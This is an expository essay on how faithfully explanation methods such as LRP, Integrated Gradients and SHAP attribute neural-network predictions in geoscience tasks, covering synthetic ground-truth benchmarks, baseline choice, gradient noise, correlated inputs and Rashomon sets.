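The full grid has 648 cells, and the rule uses the 458 that are ocean points. According to the documentation, users can assess the faithfulness of any explanation method by applying it to a model they train on the dataset. This is true only to the extent that the model has learned the rule, so two people who test the same method on different networks may get different scores.

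The arrays also allow tests beyond the published ones. Plotting the contributions at one grid point against its temperatures shows the local function, including its break points. From this and the stored slopes, a user can calculate the true slope for any map, which gives Gradient a reference it could match. To explain why one map produced a higher output than another, a user can subtract the second map's true contributions from the first's. Because the rule is additive, the difference is the exact attribution with the second map as the baseline. Integrated Gradients can use that baseline, but Input×Gradient always uses a baseline of zero.

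## How well do the methods explain convolutional networks?

On the temperature maps, the best methods scored about 0.8 for a fully connected network. Many geoscientists instead use CNNs to find shapes such as clouds or weather fronts anywhere on a map. The temperature rule treats every grid point separately, so it contains no shapes. For their 2022 test of CNNs, Mamalakis and colleagues therefore made a second dataset from drawings of circles and squares, and ran more explanation methods on it. The methods ranked differently on the drawings and showed weaknesses that the temperature maps could not have exposed. But the ground-truth explanation is also easier to dispute for the drawings than for the temperature maps.

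### Circles against squares

Each image has 65 × 65 pixels. A pixel has the value 1 if it belongs to a circular or square frame and 0 if it doesn't. The frames vary randomly in number, size and position, and never overlap. The network has to classify each image by which shape covers more pixels.

The CNN has three convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Three fully connected layers lead to two output neurons, one for "circles cover more" and one for "squares cover more". A softmax function turns their values into probabilities. Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 images, again far more than a real project would have, and tested it on another 50,000. It classified just over 99% of these correctly.

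An accuracy of 99% is weaker evidence of a close fit than an $R^2$ of 99%. In many of the images one shape clearly covers more area, and a network can classify those correctly without measuring either area precisely.

For the ground-truth explanation, each pixel contributes

$$C_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ belongs to a square frame,}\\ -1 & \text{if it belongs to a circular frame,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

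The sum of these contributions is the area of the squares minus the area of the circles, and its sign gives the correct class. One of the test images contains two square frames with 270 pixels between them and a circular frame with 180. The remaining 3,775 pixels are blank, so the sum is

$$270 \times 1 + 180 \times (-1) + 3{,}775 \times 0 = 90,$$

and squares win. Relative to a blank image, the square pixels made the network more certain of its answer and the circle pixels made it less certain. In a second example, a circle of 342 pixels beats two squares with 255. To explain the output for circles, one reverses the signs, so that the circle's pixels count as positive.

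A correct heatmap for either image must contain both positive and negative scores.

### How the heatmaps scored

The comparison included some methods that the temperature test did not. Composite LRP applies the z rule in the fully connected layers and the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers. A variant uses a flat rule in the lowest layer or layers, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values. PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of a neuron's input varies with the neuron's output, and passes relevance back only along that part.

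| Method | Approximate pattern correlation in the examples | Appearance of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 | smooth, with correct signs |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | 0.7 | similar but coarser |
| Input×Gradient (same as LRP, z rule) | 0.5–0.6 | mostly correct signs, noisy |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | mostly correct signs, noisy |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | mostly correct signs, noisy |
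| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | positive scores on all the frames |
| LRP, α1β0 rule (same as Deep Taylor) | 0.1–0.2 | smooth, positive scores on all the frames |

These figures come from a handful of images. Mamalakis and colleagues also calculated the correlations across many samples, and they report that composite LRP was systematically the best and α1β0 the worst. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore fairly secure. But the paper doesn't show the distribution of these correlations, so we can't tell how much they vary from image to image, or whether PatternAttribution is reliably worse than Integrated Gradients.

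Gradient has no score in the table because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In the first image, it still gave the squares mostly positive values and the circle mostly negative ones, but on the temperature maps its values had no relation to the true contributions. The difference probably comes from the inputs. Every frame pixel has the value 1, so Gradient and Input×Gradient agree on the frames. Temperature anomalies are often negative, and there the two methods give opposite signs.

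Smooth Gradient's values were, oddly, mostly negative for the first image and mostly positive for the second. The added noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the difference between a lit pixel and a blank one, so the averaged values probably reflect the network's response to noise more than its response to circles and squares.

### Noise in the gradients

Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients found the right frames and mostly the right signs, and noise caused most of their loss in score. Suppose that a heatmap gives each frame pixel its correct score (+1 or −1) plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gives every other pixel zero. A correlation of 0.55 would then imply noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and about a quarter of the frame pixels would have the wrong sign. A viewer could still make out the frames, but shouldn't trust the score of any single pixel.

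Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of this noise to gradient shattering, a problem that Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues identified in deep ReLU networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). Balduzzi's group took simple networks with a single number as input and plotted how the slope of the output varied with that number. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar slopes, but with 24 layers the slope varied like white noise.

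The reason lies in how ReLU networks compute slopes. A neuron is active if its output is positive, and the slope at a given input is a sum over all paths through the network that pass only through active neurons. Two inputs have correlated slopes to the extent that they share such paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $1/2^L$ of all paths is active for one input and $1/4^L$ for both, so the correlation between the two slopes is

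$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

This is 1/8 for three layers and less than 0.001 for ten. The loss is much slower in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of the layers.

The formula applies to fully connected networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also compares slopes at different inputs, whereas in a noisy heatmap the slopes differ between neighbouring pixels of the same input. So it gives a reason to expect problems in deeper networks, but it can't predict how noisy a trained CNN's heatmaps will be. The circles-and-squares network has fewer than ten layers, and max pooling may also have contributed to its noise, because it passes the slope back to only one neuron in each window.

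Composite LRP avoids most of the noise because the α1β0 rule distributes relevance in the convolutional layers using only positive fractions. This prevents large positive and negative terms from cancelling and leaving an erratic remainder, so neighbouring pixels tend to get similar scores.

### Lost signs

α1β0 highlighted all three frames and left the background at zero, but its correlation with the ground truth was only 0.1 to 0.2. The missing signs alone can explain this low score. A heatmap that marks every frame pixel in the first image +1, including the circle, has a correlation of about 0.19 with the ground truth, and the same calculation for the second image gives 0.14.

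Getting the sign wrong lowers a heatmap's score far more than leaving something out. A heatmap that marked the squares in the first image correctly and left the circle blank would have a correlation of about 0.79, higher than that of Integrated Gradients. A scientist who only wants to know where the network found relevant shapes could therefore use an α1β0 heatmap despite its very low score, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists loss of sign among the problems that matter most when a network predicts a quantity, because the explanation must then include the direction of the response.

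Composite LRP uses the same rule in the convolutional layers but keeps the signs. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one neuron that responds to squares and another to circles. The z rule in the fully connected layers gives the first neuron positive relevance and the second negative relevance. Each neuron then passes its sign down to the pixels that activated it. This works as long as the network combines evidence for and against a class only in the fully connected layers. If the convolutional layers already combine it, composite LRP would probably lose signs too.

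Mamalakis and colleagues also explained the network's output for the class it rejected, which they recommend doing in general. For the second image, they asked why the network gave squares a low probability. The ground truth for this class has positive scores on the squares and negative scores on the circle. Because the output for squares was negative before the softmax, α1β0 made all three frames negative, and Deep Taylor returned nothing. Composite LRP again matched the ground truth best.

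### Zero inputs and the shift experiment

In these images, background pixels have the value 0 and should get a score of 0, which favors any method that multiplies by the input. To remove this advantage, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frame pixels became 0 and background pixels became −1. Like converting temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius, this changes the numbers but not what they represent.

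They then adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. A neuron $j$ in the first layer originally computes $\sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j$ before its activation function. With the shifted inputs $x_i^* = x_i - 1$, they gave it the new bias

$$b_j^* = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}.$$

The neuron now computes

$$\sum_i w_{ij}(x_i - 1) + b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} = \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j,$$

exactly as before. Every later layer receives the same values, so every prediction is the same for every image.

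A single neuron with two inputs shows why some heatmaps change anyway. Its weights are 2 and −1, its bias is 0.5, and its inputs are a frame pixel (1) and a background pixel (0), so its output is 2.5. Input×Gradient gives the frame pixel $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the background pixel $0 \times (-1) = 0$. After the shift, the inputs are 0 and −1 and the bias is 1.5, so the output is still 2.5. But Input×Gradient now gives the frame pixel $0 \times 2 = 0$ and the background pixel $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, which moves the credit from the frame to the background.

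The same happened in the CNN. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most of the LRP rules assigned zero to the frames themselves and highlighted a thin line around each one. Composite LRP, which scored best on the original images, also failed. A newly trained network produced very similar heatmaps from the shifted images, so the adjusted biases didn't cause the failures.

Gradient and Smooth Gradient hardly changed, because adding a constant to the inputs doesn't affect the slopes. Composite LRP with a flat rule also gave much the same heatmap, because the flat rule ignores the input values. PatternAttribution and Deep SHAP take into account how the inputs vary in the training data, which shifts along with the images.

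The result for Integrated Gradients depends on the researchers' choice of baseline. They calculated the new ground truth with a baseline of −1 everywhere, which is a blank image after the shift, but left the baseline of Integrated Gradients at zero, which is an image with every pixel lit. In the two-input example, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients to −1 gives the frame pixel a score of $(0 + 1) \times 2 = 2$ and the background pixel a score of 0, the same as before the shift. The same correction isn't possible for Input×Gradient or the z rule.

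Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) invented the shift experiment in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Integrated Gradients gave identical heatmaps before and after a uniform shift in pixel values when the baseline was the smallest pixel value in the dataset, but different ones when the baseline was zero.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint pattern to every image and corrected the network's biases so that its predictions stayed the same. They chose the pattern to make a drawing of a cat appear in the heatmap for a digit. The cat appeared with Input×Gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but not with PatternAttribution. They conclude that a reliable method should give the same explanation whenever a change to the inputs leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

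This criticism seems too harsh on Integrated Gradients. If the same pattern $m$ is added to both the input and the baseline, the difference between them is $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, and the heatmap doesn't change. The cat appears only because the pattern was added to the input but not to the baseline. Users avoid this problem if they define the baseline by its meaning, such as "a blank image" or "average conditions", and convert it together with the data, but not if they rely on a software default of zero.

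### One prediction, four baselines

*Carefully Choose the Baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2023) examines how different baselines affect explanations in a real climate task. The data were 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model, with the same greenhouse gas emissions but different natural fluctuations. Given a map of one year's surface air temperatures from one simulation, a small fully connected network predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, the network has to separate the warming that all the simulations share from chance events such as an El Niño. On simulations not used in training, its average error was 0.068°C.

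For one simulated map of the year 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. The researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines. Both methods they used, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, satisfy completeness, so the baseline determines the sum of the scores.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
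| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The two methods gave almost identical heatmaps for each baseline, so the differences between the rows don't come from the methods. The heatmap with the 1850–1880 baseline explains why the network estimated 2022 to be warmer than the nineteenth century, and the one with the 2070–2100 baseline explains why it estimated 2022 to be cooler than the end of this century, either of which a scientist might reasonably want to know.

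A linear model has the same property. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the contribution of input $i$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is

$$w_i(x_i - x'_i).$$

The contribution of input $i$ relative to a baseline $b_i$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which equals $w_i x_i$ when the baseline is zero. The weights don't depend on the baseline, and all the variation in the heatmaps comes from the factor $x_i - b_i$.

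This formula also helps interpret the four heatmaps. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so $x_i - x'_i$ was large there, yet the scores were small. The network must have given the region little weight, and Mamalakis and colleagues reasonably conclude that it had learned to ignore these fluctuations. Similarly, the Arctic warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, but its scores were near zero. The researchers suggest that Arctic temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming.

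Their reading of the first heatmap is less convincing. They take the high scores in the tropics and subtropics as evidence that the network learned that stored heat keeps the Earth from being at 0°C. But a tropical ocean at 27°C is far from the 0°C baseline, so almost any network that gives it a positive weight will produce a high score there. The pattern depends partly on where the Celsius scale puts zero, and the network never saw a map of 0°C in training. All four explanations are mathematically correct, but the first explains the prediction relative to a 0°C Earth, a comparison few climate scientists would ask about.

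Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their baseline and use the same one for every method they compare. In their own shift experiment, mismatched baselines had put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. They also say that classification needs less experimentation with baselines, because the classes already determine what to compare the prediction with. One baseline is enough there if it contains no evidence for any class.

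### Atmospheric rivers

The drawings are simple, so Mamalakis and colleagues also checked whether the same problems appear with weather data. They used the atmospheric-river maps with experts' outlines, which come from a public collection called ClimateNet and cover only 456 days. They cut each day's map into six pieces, which gave them 2,370 training examples and 366 test examples. Each example has 192 × 192 pixels and three layers of data, for the east–west wind, the north–south wind and the amount of water vapour. A CNN almost twice as deep as the first one classified each piece as containing no atmospheric river, one, or at least two.

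It was right 62% of the time. The outlines can't serve as a ground-truth explanation, so the researchers could only look for the artefacts they already knew from the circles and squares.

The researchers examined one example in detail, in which the network correctly found at least two rivers. For the east–west wind, the heatmaps from Gradient, Smooth Gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule were too noisy to interpret. The α1β0 rule again gave only positive scores. PatternAttribution mostly highlighted the wind around one of the two rivers. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds around both rivers most clearly, and composite LRP with a flat rule gave two patches that lined up closely with the experts' outlines. When the researchers used the methods to explain why the network gave "no rivers" a low probability, they found roughly the same patterns with opposite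 signs.

The artefacts carry over to weather data, at least in this example. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the extra noise to the network's greater depth, but the deeper network also had about 190 times less training data and was far less accurate. A poorly fitted network may well have erratic slopes at any depth. Two other results also suggest that depth isn't the only cause. Deep SHAP was as noisy as Integrated Gradients on the circles and squares but among the clearest methods on the deeper network. When the researchers repeated the baseline study with 12 hidden layers instead of 2, they got very similar heatmaps, although that task is nearly linear and therefore easier. Training networks of different depths on the same data, to the same accuracy, would isolate the effect of depth.

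Because the heatmap matches the experts' outlines, the researchers conclude that the network based its decision on winds associated with the rivers, and that this may make it more trustworthy. This is close to trusting a heatmap because it looks sensible, which they criticise elsewhere. A single correct prediction also can't show why the network was wrong 38% of the time.

For such cases, they advise applying many methods and interpreting the results together, bearing in mind the weaknesses of each. This is better than relying on one method, but agreement between related methods is weaker evidence. Composite LRP, its flat variant and α1β0 all use the same rule in most or all of the convolutional layers, so they would probably agree even if that rule were misleading. Researchers can also use evaluation scores that don't require a known answer, as Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) do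 for climate science in *Finding the right XAI method*.

### Does each pixel have one correct score?

On the temperature maps, each grid point's contribution was unique because it depended only on the point's own value. In the drawings, a lit pixel counts as +1 or −1 depending on whether it is part of a square or a circle, which depends on the pixels around it. Mamalakis and colleagues give this as the reason the task suits a CNN. But it also means that the known rule isn't an additive function of the pixels in the sense the uniqueness argument requires. They still treat the rule as a sum of separate contributions with an objectively derivable ground truth, and they don't discuss the objection that follows.

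The known rule adds up the contributions of whole frames. Removing the circle from the first image raises the sum by 180, whatever else is in the image, so the circle's total contribution is −180. The rule doesn't determine how to divide this total among the circle's 180 pixels, so giving each pixel an equal share is a convention, though a natural one. Determining the division would require knowing the correct output for an image with part of a frame missing, and the dataset contains no such images.

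A network could follow a different division and still be right every time. The area of a square frame with outer width $a$ and thickness $t$ is

$$a^2 - (a - 2t)^2 = 4t(a - t).$$

A network could use the positions of the corners to compute the frame's width and a small piece of one side to compute its thickness, and ignore the other pixels. A faithful heatmap for this network would highlight only the corners and that piece, so it would score poorly against a ground truth that gives every pixel of the frame the same value.

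Experiments on similar shapes make such shortcuts plausible. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues took a CNN trained to recognise photographs and retrained it to tell outlines of circles from outlines of squares. It misclassified less than 2% of new images. But when shown large squares with sides made of small half-circles, it classified all of them as circles. It also classified large circles made of corner-shaped pieces as squares, unless the pieces were very small. The network was judging the shapes mainly by small stretches of their outlines. The earlier *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports similar behaviour for silhouettes of objects. Scrambling a silhouette's parts hardly affected the network's classifications, but giving the outline a jagged edge made them extremely poor.

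Mamalakis and colleagues' network compared areas, a different task, so these findings may not apply to it. Their shift experiment does give a hint about how it works, though. Input×Gradient can highlight a line around each frame only if the output is sensitive to the background pixels next to the frame. Those pixels were zero in the original images, so the method hid this sensitivity. A network that relies on edges would behave this way, but so might one that measures area, since lighting up a pixel beside a frame makes the frame slightly larger.

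The objection affects some results more than others. Any sensible division of the circle's −180 leaves the circle with a negative total, so the positive totals from α1β0 and PatternAttribution are wrong. The gap between composite LRP and Integrated Gradients is less certain. The ground truth is uniform within each frame and composite LRP produces smooth heatmaps, so it would have an advantage even if the network relied more on some pixels than on others. Summing each method's scores over whole frames before comparing them with the ground truth would remove this advantage. It would also average out much of the noise in Integrated Gradients, and the two methods might then score much more alike.

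## What if the network learned a different rule?

Suppose that two inputs always have the same value, so $x_1 = x_2$, and that the known rule is $y = x_1$. The second input plays no part in the rule, but a network that computes

$$\hat F(x) = a x_1 + (1 - a)x_2$$

makes perfect predictions whatever the value of $a$. A faithful explanation credits the first input with $ax_1$ and the second with $(1-a)x_2$, which matches the known rule only if $a = 1$. If $a = 0$, the network relies only on the duplicate, as in the earlier example with $x_3$. If $a = 3$ and the inputs are positive, the second input gets a negative score. More data wouldn't help, because $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in every example.

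The random starting weights can determine which value of $a$ training settles on. The simplest example is a network with no hidden layer, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 and still differ by 0.4. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Two people who train this network on the same data can therefore get explanations that rank the inputs in opposite orders, even though each explanation is correct for its own network.

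### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call a collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes, the exact definition varies with the purpose of the study. In a common version, the set contains every model $f$ of a given class whose average error $L(f)$ is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best model's:

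$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon.$$

According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), finding every model in a Rashomon set is computationally infeasible, so researchers train a sample of models instead.

We can calculate the set for the two-input example. Let both inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, so they are similar but no longer identical. The network's error has variance $2(1-a)^2(1-\rho)$, as in the earlier calculation for two neighbouring grid points. If we accept every network that explains at least 99% of the variance, $a$ can be anywhere within $\sqrt{0.01/(2(1-\rho))}$ of 1.

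| Correlation of the inputs | Possible weight on $x_1$ (true value 1) | Possible weight on $x_2$ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 to 1.22 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 to 1.71 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
| 0.999 | −1.24 to 3.24 | −2.24 to 2.24 |

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and only one drives the output, a network can put most of its weight on the wrong one and still reach an $R^2$ of 99%. At a correlation of 0.999, it can reach the same $R^2$ while giving the true driver a weight with the wrong sign. Because the inputs are not exact copies, further training on more data can narrow the range of weights that fit.

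*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each network, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it always places one feature above another. Suppose that two networks in the Rashomon set rely on the same two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to follow each network, so it changes when retraining produces the other one. Declaring a tie would keep the ranking stable, but then it would no longer be complete. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

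The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models. This makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. In the example with identical inputs, $a$ averages one half over many random starts, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get equal credit. Equal credit fairly reflects what can be learned from the data, but it doesn't match the known rule.

### 360 networks on increasingly correlated maps

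Mamalakis and colleagues relied on a close fit between the trained network and the known rule to make their comparisons fair. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tried to break that assumption. They kept the additive framework and the fully connected network used with the original temperature dataset, but strengthened the correlations between grid points in nine steps. At each step, they made datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps. On each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

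To strengthen the correlations, they mixed each correlation matrix with a matrix $J$ that contains only ones:

$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i J.$$

The researchers started from the observed correlations and raised the weight $w_i$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If they applied the formula exactly as printed, two grid points with no observed correlation have a correlation of 0.10 in the first step, 0.50 in the third, 0.94 in the sixth and over 0.999 in the ninth. By then, each map is close to a single temperature over the whole ocean. The mixing weakens some negative correlations, so they checked that the correlations still grew overall in absolute size.

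They ran Gradient, Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP on 100 training maps and 100 validation maps for every network, using Gradient only as a sanity check. For KernelSHAP, they used 10,000 evaluations of the network per heatmap, because with 5,000 or fewer the heatmap changed from one run to the next. They could have mistaken that variation for a difference between networks. They also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input, but dropped it because its heatmaps had almost no agreement with the truth.

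For each map, they calculated the pattern correlation between each network's heatmap and the ground-truth explanation. They also compared the ten networks' heatmaps with one another, which a scientist can do on real data too.

With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth. The average even rose at first, which surprised the researchers, who suspect that the correlated maps made the prediction task easier. But the scores became more spread out, which the average alone does not show. The spread jumped sharply at the sixth step, with some heatmaps matching the truth well and others poorly.

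With more training data, average agreement rose and the spread shrank. With one million maps, the heatmaps consistently matched the truth closely even when correlations were very strong, though still imperfectly when $R^2$ approached 1. KernelSHAP gave much the same results as Input×Gradient.

The one-million-map result is reassuring about the methods but not about real applications, because observational records are much closer in size to the smallest dataset, where the spread was widest. In synthetic tests of five explanation methods, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. They recommend repeating such evaluations with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights.

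Two features of the design make the effect of correlation harder to isolate. Krell and colleagues drew a new known rule for each step, so some of the difference between steps may come from the rule. Stronger correlations also make the temperature maps smoother, which probably leaves fewer independent patches in each heatmap. A score based on fewer patches varies more by chance, so part of the wider spread could come from the measure.

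### Did the networks differ, or did the methods fail?

A wide spread could mean that the networks learned different rules or that the explanation methods work badly on correlated inputs. To separate these possibilities, Krell and colleagues measured faithfulness without using the known rule. In one test, they set 50 randomly chosen grid points to zero and recorded the change in the network's output. After 30 repetitions, they calculated the correlation between these changes and the summed scores of the points set to zero. In the other test, they changed one grid point at a time to each of five values and compared the average change in the output with the size of that point's score.

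Both measures rose slightly and then barely changed as the correlations grew stronger. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps described the networks about as well as before, and that the networks had learned different functions that predicted equally well. A third measure is consistent with this, as it showed the scores becoming less concentrated on a few grid points, as one would expect if the networks relied on many similar neighbouring points.

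The faithfulness tests have the usual weakness of deletion tests, because setting 50 scattered points to average conditions produces a very odd map when all the surrounding points are strongly warm. But the sample-size results support the same conclusion. The formula for Input×Gradient doesn't depend on how many maps the network was trained on. If correlated inputs alone had made the method fail, extra training data would not have fixed it, so the extra data must have changed the networks.

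The researchers also offer evidence that seems weaker. They applied SHAP to square blocks of grid points, treating each block as one input, and compared the results with sums of single-point SHAP scores. The two versions agreed with the truth almost equally well, which the researchers take as a sign that correlated inputs were not distorting SHAP. But for an additive function with a fixed baseline, the two versions are equal by definition, because removing a block changes the output by the sum of its points' contributions. Since the networks had learned a nearly additive rule, the two versions were almost certain to give similar results.

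Adding up the Shapley values of the inputs in a block can give a different result from treating the block as a single player when inputs in the block interact with inputs outside it. For $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, each input has a Shapley value of one third, so the first two add up to two thirds. If those two form one block, the only players are the block and $x_3$, and each gets one half.

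### Agreement as a warning sign

Researchers working with real data can't compare a heatmap with the true explanation, but they can retrain the network and see whether the heatmap changes. Krell and colleagues found that when the ten networks' heatmaps for a map agreed more closely with one another, they also agreed more closely with the ground-truth explanation, in a roughly linear relationship. They suggest treating disagreement between retrained networks as a warning against drawing physical conclusions, but note that other datasets and kinds of network still need testing.

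A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each heatmap equals the true contributions plus an error. Scale the true contributions to variance 1, and split the error into a part with variance $s$ that all the networks share and a part with variance $v$ that is specific to each network. If all these parts are uncorrelated, then

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s + v}}, \qquad r_{\text{networks}} = \frac{1 + s}{1 + s + v}.$$

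Without a shared error, $r_{\text{networks}}$ is the square of $r_{\text{truth}}$, so an agreement of 0.64 between networks implies an agreement of 0.8 with the truth. But if $s = 1$ and $v = 0$, the networks agree perfectly and each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the truth. Under these assumptions, the networks' typical agreement with the truth can be no higher than the square root of their agreement with each other. Low agreement between networks therefore implies low typical agreement with the truth, but high agreement could come from a shared error.

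Training can easily produce the same error in every network. In the earlier example, the rule is $y = x_1$, but the second input could always be twice the first, so $x_2 = 2x_1$. If both weights start near zero, gradient descent changes the second one twice as fast because its input is twice as large. The weights end near 0.2 and 0.4, and the inputs contribute $0.2x_1$ and $0.4 \times 2x_1 = 0.8x_1$. In every retrained network, about 80% of the output comes from an input that isn't in the rule, and the networks' heatmaps agree almost perfectly.

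This error couldn't arise in Krell and colleagues' data, where every grid point has the same variance, but it could arise with real temperature anomalies unless researchers rescale them first. The synthetic data were also favourable because the inputs included every driver. If the real driver were heat below the surface and the networks received only surface temperatures, they would all have to rely on the same substitutes for it.

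Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, certain objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background helped to predict the label. The researchers used five different seeds to train vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and can combine information from any of them. On average, these networks classified 96% of test images correctly, but Integrated Gradients placed only 49% of its total score on the object. The standard deviation of this share between seeds was just 1.6 percentage points. Networks with equal shares can still produce different heatmaps, but retraining gave no sign of a problem. The share varied much more for the CNNs, with an average of 53% and a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so retraining them would have given some warning.

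*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports similar stability. It used heatmaps to measure how much two types of CNN relied on shortcuts, which are misleading cues that happen to predict the label, and these measures changed little across seeds. A scientist who finds high agreement should therefore also vary what the networks have in common, such as the architecture, input scaling or the period the data come from. The most useful data are those in which the usual correlation does not hold, such as years when the Indian Ocean was warm and the eastern Pacific was not.

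### Grouping neighbouring grid points

If networks differ mainly in how they divide credit among similar inputs, adding up the scores of those inputs should remove the difference. When $x_1 = x_2$, the two scores add up to $x_1$ for any value of $a$. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2024), in *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, give an example in which two perfectly correlated inputs have values of 2 and 4. Under three functions with the same output, the inputs get scores of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.25, but their score as a group is 0.5 in each case.

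The 2025 study tested this on the temperature maps, using four of the ten networks and blocks from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 grid points. Even 2 × 2 blocks substantially raised SHAP's agreement with the truth compared with single points, and the gain tended to be larger on the more strongly correlated datasets. Agreement between the networks followed much the same pattern. Krell and colleagues infer that the networks differed mostly within small neighbourhoods.

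Summing would also help if the errors were ordinary noise. Suppose the true contributions are equal within each 2 × 2 block, and a heatmap adds independent noise at every point, giving it a correlation of 0.5 with the true contributions. Summing each block multiplies the variance of the true contributions by 16 but that of the noise by only 4, which raises the correlation to 0.76. The improvement therefore shows that the errors were local, but not that the heatmap had shifted contributions between neighbouring points.

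Grouping grid points into blocks lowers the resolution. A 2 × 2 block on this grid is more than 2,000 km across at the equator, and about a dozen 8 × 8 blocks cover the whole ocean. Square blocks also can't combine correlated regions on opposite sides of the Pacific. The 2024 poster proposes grouping points by their correlations instead of their positions, with small clusters nested inside larger ones.

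The same poster shows that grouping can also change the conclusion about FogNet, a CNN that predicts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data. The researchers shuffled inputs between examples and measured how much predictive skill was lost. When they shuffled all the inputs for temperature and moisture at different heights in the lower atmosphere together, this group appeared to provide about 20% of the skill. When they shuffled small blocks within each input layer instead, the group seemed to contribute so little that it could be discarded. They suggest that FogNet had learned large-scale vertical patterns, which remain detectable when any single block is shuffled.

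For FogNet, the coarse explanation contains information that the fine one misses. Each is right about the effect of its own kind of shuffling, so running both is better than choosing one. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models*, combined such results with meteorological knowledge and found a likely weakness in FogNet, which relied on patterns associated with the most common type of fog even when it predicted other types.

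### Networks with hand-set weights

Another way to deal with the Rashomon set is to build networks by hand instead of training them, as Lee and colleagues do. Each hand-built network isolates a single behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a logical condition. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on data from the same rules.

In one of their tests, a second input can cancel the first. A single ReLU neuron can do this. For $x$ between 0 and 100, the neuron

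$$\text{ReLU}(x - 100c)$$

outputs $x$ if the switch $c$ is 0 and outputs zero if $c$ is 1. When the switch is on, the neuron is inactive, so the slopes for both inputs are zero and Input×Gradient gives both a score of zero. Integrated Gradients does the same when $x$ is below 100, because the neuron stays inactive all along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(x,1)$. The reference credits $x$ with $+x$ and $c$ with $-x$. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the inputs and give half of each amount.

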